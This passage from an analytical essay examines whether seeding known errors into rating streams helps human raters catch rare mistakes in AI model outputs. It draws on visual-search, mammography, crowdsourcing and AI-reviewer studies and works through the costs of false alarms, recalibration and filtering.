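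Officers can recognise some fictional threats by their flaws. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they had picked the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag. Officers who learn to spot such flaws may score well on TIP without getting better at finding weapons.

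Seeding also does not stop attention from declining. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which TIP showed that officers under a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. Their hit rate first fell by 2%, then declined faster the longer they worked.

### Catch trials against a second reader

Chen and Howe tested whether seeding could replace a second reader in breast screening. In the Australian system, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe proposed using one reader per mammogram and filling the saved time with catch trials, extra images that always contain a target. The reader would get feedback only on the catch trials.

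Their laboratory version used a faint letter T on a noisy background. Under double reading, a T appeared in 4% of images. Under the new protocol, 4% of the real images still had a T, but adding about 71 catch trials for every 100 real images raised the overall prevalence to 44%. Chen and Howe told the observers about the catch trials and their purpose, because a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. Observers could also correct slips before moving on. A second experiment replaced the letters with blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Each experiment had 20 reviewers and 14 observers, nearly all of whom worked under both protocols.

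Chen and Howe resampled their data to estimate the odds that each measure was higher or lower with catch trials:

| With catch trials | Letters | Simulated tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate higher | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| False-alarm rate higher | 6 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| d′ higher | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| c lower (readier to flag) | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

Only the rise in false alarms for the simulated tumours meets the usual 95% standard, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Those false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, while sensitivity was as likely to have fallen as risen, and observers did not search for longer than before. With the letters, which were easier to tell from the background, a gain in sensitivity was slightly more likely than not, and observers took 22.8 seconds to answer "absent" instead of 13.5. Chen and Howe concluded that hospitals should not try the protocol.

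The result is weaker evidence against seeding than that advice suggests, because the study compared one reader with catch trials to two readers without them. Both arrangements had about the same sensitivity and took a similar amount of work. The study did not test one reader without catch trials, which is the situation most raters are in.

The protocols also combined verdicts differently. Double reading counted a target as found if both observers flagged it, or if one did and the reviewer agreed. With catch trials, the single observer had to flag the target and at least one of two reviewers had to agree. If every person independently flagged 70% of targets, double reading would find 78% of them and the catch-trial protocol 64%. Hits probably rose despite this stricter rule, so the catch trials may have made individual observers much more willing to flag targets than the final figures show.

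Seeding seems to add the fewest false alarms when people can easily check a suspected target. Becker and colleagues' students almost never mistook an L for a T, and extra targets barely changed their false-alarm rate. Raters can similarly check a suspect sum by looking again. Misleading emphasis or a weak argument is harder to confirm, like a blurred disc, so a rater who expects many such errors will probably wrongly reject more outputs.

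### Test images in a labelling contest

The second study by Epping and colleagues most closely resembles a rating programme. They ran contests on DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images for prizes. The 290 participants judged whether a white blood cell was a blast. Two thirds of the images appeared unlabelled to participants and came with no feedback, and 20% of these were blasts in every contest. The remaining third were test images with known answers, and participants received feedback on them. Blasts made up 20% of the test images in some contests and 50% in others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

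With balanced test images, participants missed fewer of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error became much more even. Test images were only a third of the total, so balancing them raised the overall share of blasts only from 20% to 30%. Participants evidently gave a lot of weight to the images on which they learned the answer. By contrast, adding feedback to Becker and colleagues' seeded letters brought little reliable benefit, perhaps because a novice is less sure of a blast than of a T.

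Participants may have been responding to the contest's prizes and not to a mistaken belief about prevalence. Only the test images counted towards their place on the leaderboard, so anyone who wanted to win should have used the best criterion for those images. That criterion is neutral when half of the images are blasts and more reluctant to call a blast when a fifth are. A developer who pays bonuses for verdicts on seeded errors would create the same incentive, so the result may carry over whichever explanation is right. The study had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether realistic test images were better or worse than none.

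### Correcting the verdicts afterwards

Epping and colleagues also used the test images to correct people's answers after the event. Recalibration replaces a stated probability p with a corrected probability f:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The test images show how often the cell really was a blast when people gave a certain answer, and α and β are the values that best bring the two into line. A β above zero raises every probability, and an α above 1 pushes them away from 50%. Epping and colleagues did this for each participant and then again for the average answer of nine participants. These are the results for unlabelled images when 20% of the test images were blasts, with anything above 50% counted as a "yes":

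| Source of the label | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people answering yes or no | 28% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected one by one | About 55% | Under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected one by one and as a crowd | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individuals made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues regard this as an overcorrection, but it also reduced total mistakes. In 1,000 images, of which 200 show blasts, an uncorrected person makes about 175 mistakes (75 misses and 100 false alarms), and a corrected person makes about 140 (116 misses and 24 false alarms). This fits the formula for the best criterion, which implies that someone who wants only to minimize total mistakes should seldom answer "yes" when blasts are rare and the evidence is weak.

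The second correction works because a crowd's combined evidence can be stronger than its average answer suggests. Suppose three people know that 20% of cells are blasts, and each independently sees enough evidence in an image to raise the probability to 35%. Their average answer is 35%, but their combined evidence puts the probability at 71%. Real people notice many of the same features, so the combined probability would be lower. In one of the study's simulated crowds, about 75% of the images with an average answer between 29% and 43% were blasts.

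If α is 1, raising an average of 35% to 75% requires a β of about 1.7. Every image with an average above roughly 15% then counts as a blast. Correcting the averages this way cut the crowd's miss rate to 9% without increasing the share of blasts among the test images. Even without the correction, averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer blasts than counting nine yes-or-no votes, because a hesitant "no" at 45% raises the average more than a confident one at 5%.

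The gains carried over to AI models trained on the labels. Image classifiers trained on the nine-person votes missed 24% of blasts in new images, slightly fewer than the 28% missing from the labels themselves. In the contests with few blasts among the test images, classifiers trained on the fully corrected labels had the lowest miss rate. All the classifiers gave less accurate probabilities than their training labels did, so a developer who needs reliable probabilities may have to correct the model as well.

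A rating programme could copy this method by asking raters how likely each output is to be wrong. It would need several raters per output and seeded errors that are as hard to spot as natural ones. If seeded errors were easier, the correction would be too small for natural errors. Epping and colleagues divided one pool of cell images at random into test images and unlabelled ones, so the two sets were equally hard. They also advise keeping one realistic set of test items for measuring performance and another, with more targets, for feedback.

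### Changing the feedback instead of the items

Manipulated feedback can make people more willing to flag targets, even without seeding. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (Schwark, Sandry and colleagues, 2012) starts from the idea that people try to keep their numbers of misses and false alarms equal. For a person with a d′ of 2, the two are equal at 50% prevalence when the person misses 16% of the targets. At 10% prevalence, they are equal when the person misses about 39%, which gives 39 misses and 39 false alarms per 1,000 displays.

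If so, people who believe they have missed more targets should lower their criterion. On a fifth of the displays without a target, Schwark and colleagues therefore falsely told participants that they had missed one. These participants found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms. They also earned and lost points for their answers, which may have contributed.

In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) removed the points and used invented summaries of performance. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which had a cancer. After each block, some read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. They then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback, but raised more false alarms and took longer to answer "absent". Their d′ was no different.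 Telling people they were doing better than average changed nothing. An alarming summary can evidently shift the criterion, even though Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of ordinary summaries.

Kunar and colleagues tried to avoid the extra false alarms by telling 20 other people that they were also raising too many of them. These people still raised more false alarms than a control group, and the fall in misses was no longer statistically reliable. With 20 people per group, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate benefit.

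An honest appeal worked better. In the last experiment, participants who read a passage on why finding cancers matters missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral passage, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses in searches for letters but not in mammograms. Each result comes from one session with students or other volunteers, and raters might stop responding to such a passage after a week. Still, a developer could easily try the passage before seeding any errors.

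### What seeded errors would change for raters

Across these studies, seeding changes the criterion more reliably than sensitivity. A change in criterion alone can be enough to improve training. If seeded errors made Rater B from the first section perform like Rater A, training would penalise each remaining error about 40% more. With a model that is wrong 1% of the time, the rater would approve 1.6 naturally occurring errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 5, but would also reject more correct outputs.

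Gains in sensitivity are less certain. Sensitivity rose when cytologists and airport officers had bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and probably when students learned where to look for a particular letter. In both cases people saw many examples of what they were looking for, so seeding may help raters most when they don't yet know what a model's errors look like.

None of these experiments used text or code, and all of them seeded targets that the researchers could easily produce. A developer can reuse errors that earlier raters caught, but can't easily find the ones they missed. If the benefit is as specific as it was for Becker and colleagues' letters, seeding an older model's typical errors would help raters catch those errors but not the new kinds that a better model makes.

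## What seeding costs a rating programme and how it can mislead

The extra false alarms that come with seeding are expensive because a good model produces far more correct outputs than wrong ones.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and its raters have a d′ of 2. Without seeding, they use a criterion of 1, miss 50 errors and reject about 225 correct outputs. If seeding lowers their criterion to 0, they miss about 16 errors but reject about 1,570 correct outputs. They catch 34 more errors but reject about 1,345 more correct outputs, roughly 40 for each extra error caught.

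As raters lower their criterion, they wrongly flag more correct outputs for each additional error they catch. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 catches 19 more errors, with about 23 correct outputs wrongly flagged for each. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0 catches another 15, with about 61 wrongly flagged for each.

### When the extra rejections are worth it

If the developer simply asks the model for another answer, 40 unnecessary rejections use only some computing time. If a person has to spend ten minutes on each one, they take just under seven hours. When an escaped error takes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, the shift still saves more time than it uses on average. But the total time lost is lowest, on average, at a criterion of about 0.25, so seeding that pushed raters to 0 would go slightly too far.

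A second look at the rejected outputs can clear most of the correct ones. At a criterion of 0, raters reject about 1,655 outputs, of which 84 are wrong. If an equally able second rater judges these independently with the same criterion, 71 errors and about 250 correct outputs stay rejected. Compared with no seeding, the programme then misses 29 errors instead of 50 and rejects about 25 more correct outputs. The second look requires about 1,655 extra verdicts.

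However, only 5% of the rejected outputs are wrong, so the second rater also faces a low-prevalence task. With a criterion of 1, this rater would clear half of the errors that the first rater caught. In all, 58 errors would get through, more than without seeding. If the second rater were more expert, with a d′ of 3, and used a criterion of 0, about 21 errors would get through and only 105 correct outputs would stay rejected.

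### How many errors to seed

Rearranging the previous section's prevalence formula gives the share of the stream, s, that a developer must seed so that raters see errors in a chosen share π of all items when the model's error rate is p:

s = (π − p) / (1 − p)

With an error rate of 1%, this works out as follows:

| Share of errors that raters see | Share of the stream seeded | Seeds added to 10,000 outputs |
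|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 421 |
| 10% | 9% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 19% | 2,375 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 9,800 |

No experiment shows which of these shares would lower a rater's criterion from 1 to 0. The criterion of Peltier and Becker's students shifted by about 0.8 between 10% and 50% prevalence, so the full shift might require seeding half the stream. Smaller shares may achieve much less. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues seeded a sixth of the stream, which raised prevalence from 10% to 25%. In a later experiment, seeding raised the hit rate by only about six percentage points, compared with the 34 assumed in the example.

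Seeding half the stream nearly doubles the work. For about the same money, a second rater could judge all 10,000 outputs, and the developer could reject any output that either rater flagged. If both raters kept a criterion of 1 and judged independently, they would miss 25 errors and reject about 445 correct outputs. That is about nine more correct outputs rejected for each extra error caught, compared with 40 for seeding. This is the best case for a second rater, since a convincing error may fool both people.

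As models improve, each extra error caught also requires more seeds and leads raters to reject more correct outputs. At an error rate of 0.1%, the developer needs about 2,490 seeds to reach 20% prevalence, slightly more than before, but 10,000 outputs contain only ten natural errors. If raters moved their criterion from 1 to 0, they would catch three or four more of these errors and reject about 400 more correct outputs for each one.

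### Why seeds must stay out of the reward data

If the developer seeds half the stream and raters miss 16% of the seeds, they approve about 1,555 planted errors, compared with 16 natural ones. A reward model trained on all the verdicts would learn from about 100 times as many wrong approvals as one trained only on the verdicts on natural items. The developer knows which items are seeds and can easily remove the verdicts on them before training.

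Seeds that raters correctly reject can also mislead the reward model, which might learn to detect tampering instead of errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to tell unaltered ChatGPT code from code in which paid contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size, so a large reward model might be able to recognise seeds.

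Planted errors can still be useful for training a different model. OpenAI used inserted bugs to train CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. The contractor who inserted each bug also described it, so the people comparing critiques knew what a good one should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed much worse. These data were valuable because of what the contractor knew about the bug, whereas a rater judging a planted error is only guessing at an answer the developer already has.

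### How rating programmes use known-answer items

Rating programmes already mix in items with known answers, often called gold items, mainly to find careless raters. *DARC* (2026), a paper on aligning language models, describes a protocol in which about 10% of the items are quality checks. Some are attention checks, and others are outputs the researchers have already scored. The researchers exclude raters who repeatedly fail the attention checks or who differ too much from the reference scores on more than, for example, 20% of the gold items. They then discard the affected ratings and have other raters redo the work.

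Such checks need far fewer items than seeding to raise prevalence does. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who judged all 10,000 outputs would need 100 gold items, while raising prevalence to 20% takes almost 24 times as many items.

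For language tasks, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends gold items that have near-certain answers and look like ordinary items. Such answers can be hard to find, because people may reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that preference data often have no true answer. The items with the most certain answers may also be the easiest. If so, they would show whether a rater is paying attention but not how many subtle errors the rater misses.

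Gold items can change verdicts even when the programme uses them only for quality control. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) had 255 online workers judge whether products matched a shopper's search. Every 20 ordinary results came with five gold items, and workers saw an explanation whenever they judged a gold item wrongly. Among the ordinary results, 83% of the products did not match the search. Workers correctly identified 70% of the non-matching products when 8% of the gold items were non-matching, and 83% when 84% of the gold items were.

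Individual workers were most accurate when the split of gold answers resembled that of the ordinary results, but majority votes were most accurate when the split was fairly even. Majority votes were right 87.7% of the time with an even split and 85% with a realistic one. This difference is small and needs replication. The study is still valuable because its workers read search queries and product listings, which is closer to judging text than searching for letters or weapons is.

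### Estimating how many natural errors raters miss

Seeds can also show how many errors get through. If raters miss a share m of the seeds and the programme confirms C natural errors among the rejected outputs, the estimated number of missed natural errors is

C × m / (1 − m)

In the example with a criterion of 0, raters miss 16% of seeds and catch 84 of the 100 natural errors, so the formula correctly gives 16 missed errors. The formula works only if raters miss natural errors as often as seeds. If they missed 16% of the seeds but 50% of the natural errors, they would catch 50 natural errors, and the developer would estimate nine missed errors instead of the actual 50.

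Familiarity with the seeds can cause this kind of mistake. Le and colleagues warn that people who return to a task can learn its gold items, and workers can also flag items that repeat because the pool is small. Suppose raters recognise a third of the seeds and reject them all, but catch only half of the other seeds and half of the natural errors. Their miss rate on the seeds would be 33%, but they would miss 50% of the natural errors.

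A developer who asks raters only whether the seeds look artificial may underestimate how many have flaws. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, security officers rated 14% of projected threats as artificial when asked in general. When asked about specific flaws, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, they found flaws in 24%.

Even perfectly realistic seeds change the behaviour they measure. Adding 100 seeds to the 10,000 outputs raises the share of errors that raters see from 1% to about 2%. The 16% miss rate under heavy seeding lasts only as long as the seeding affects raters. If the developer stops seeding to save money and the raters' criterion returns to 1, the miss rate returns to 50%, and the developer no longer has seeds to detect the increase.

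### How planted errors differ from natural ones

The clearest recent comparison of planted errors and a model's own errors comes from *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested an automated checker that decided whether to withhold a model's answers to questions about a database. The study planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The checker withheld all the planted errors of four kinds and 70–90% of the other four, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. It also withheld between a third and two fifths of unaltered correct answers, which is only slightly lower. A developer who tested this checker only on planted errors would have greatly overrated it, though people may not show the same gap.

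Seeds can also be harder to spot than natural errors. OpenAI's contractors used an AI critic while inserting bugs and checked that it missed each one in at least one of three attempts. McAleese and colleagues found these bugs harder for people to catch, and more severe on average, than natural bugs that raters had already found. But those natural bugs are an easy sample because someone had caught every one, so the finding doesn't show how the inserted bugs compare with natural bugs that nobody noticed.

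Seeds can look realistic without covering the right kinds of error. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the AI-written faulty programs for students' work and rated the AI's errors as more plausible than real ones (an average of 4.3 compared with 3.8). But about two thirds of the AI's errors were faulty conditions or mistakes at the limits of a range, while more than a quarter of the students' programs fitted none of the named categories.

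The measured miss rate can depend heavily on which kinds of error are seeded. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. On the astrophysics papers, one version of Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors but only 27% of the misrepresented citations. Its measured miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 73%, depending on the proportions of these two kinds of error. Detection also generally rose with the severity of the errors, which the researchers also chose.

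A developer could reduce this problem by estimating misses separately for each kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, suggests that if reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of some kind, the true number of natural ones is about ten times the number they find. This method fails for errors that nobody catches. In Litvak's test of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the AI systems together missed seven, all of them omissions. Litvak had also replaced an earlier set of errors because the models found them too easily, so the detection rates partly depend on how hard Litvak made the final set.

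The most direct check is to have experts look for errors in outputs that raters approved. But at a criterion of 0, only about two in every 1,000 approved outputs are wrong. If experts wrongly found fault with 1% of the correct ones, they would report about 12 errors instead of two. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) show in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* how hard it is to get reliable labels. They studied natural errors in 237 AI solutions to physics problems, because planted flaws may not resemble the ones models make. Physicists' verdicts on whether a solution contained an error matched those from a separate debate between AI models in only 79% of the cases that both covered. Of the 99 questions the team examined closely, 16 had a published reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

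### Alternatives to seeding

Researchers have tested three alternatives on people, though on different tasks:

| Method | Task on which people tested it | Main difficulty in a rating programme |
|---|---|---|
| Probability answers with recalibration | Classifying blood cells | Needs several raters per output |
| Filtering | Re-rating ChatGPT answers | Raters don't see the errors the filter misses |
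| Higher pay for rare errors | Timed visual search | The developer has to confirm each catch |

Recalibration greatly reduced misses in the contests run by Epping and colleagues, but only when they applied it to the average of nine people's answers. Collecting nine verdicts on each of 10,000 outputs would cost far more than seeding half the stream.

Filtering removes outputs that are probably correct, so errors are more common among those that raters judge. Suppose an automated checker flags 80% of the 100 errors and 10% of the 9,900 correct outputs. Raters then judge 1,070 outputs instead of 10,000, and 7.5% of these are wrong instead of 1%. At a criterion of 0, raters and checker together would miss 33 errors and reject 157 correct outputs. If the raters kept a criterion of 1, together they would miss 60 errors, more than if the raters had judged everything.

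A poor filter would be worse. If the database checker performed as it did in its study, it would flag 44 of the errors and at least 3,300 correct outputs. Only 1.3% of the flagged outputs would be wrong, and the other 56 errors would never reach a rater.

OpenAI tested CriticGPT as a filter on training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly low ratings. CriticGPT may have flagged worse answers, helped contractors see real problems, or led them to accept problems that weren't there. The comparison can't separate these effects, and it didn't test whether people become more alert when a larger share of the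 outputs is wrong. But this filtering can find natural errors that raters have missed, which would make better seeds than the errors they have already caught.

Paying raters more for catching rare errors means they lose more by missing one, and it doesn't require adding items. In the experiments by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, the regression results imply that the odds of missing the rarest target were about 3.6 times those of missing the most common one when both targets earned the same points. When the rarest target earned more, the ratio fell to about 2.1. The searches had a one-second deadline and half of the displays contained a target, so the result may not carry over to raters who seldom see an error. The small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered for checking AI-extracted figures had no effect.

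A developer also can't pay raters for catching natural errors without checking which of their rejections were right. At a criterion of 0, that means checking 1,655 rejections to reward 84 catches. Liu and colleagues propose tying the bonus to gold items, which is easier to run but again requires realistic seeds. In their model, the developer's loss from being unable to observe raters' effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so increasing n from 100 to 400 cuts the loss by a factor of only about 2.3.
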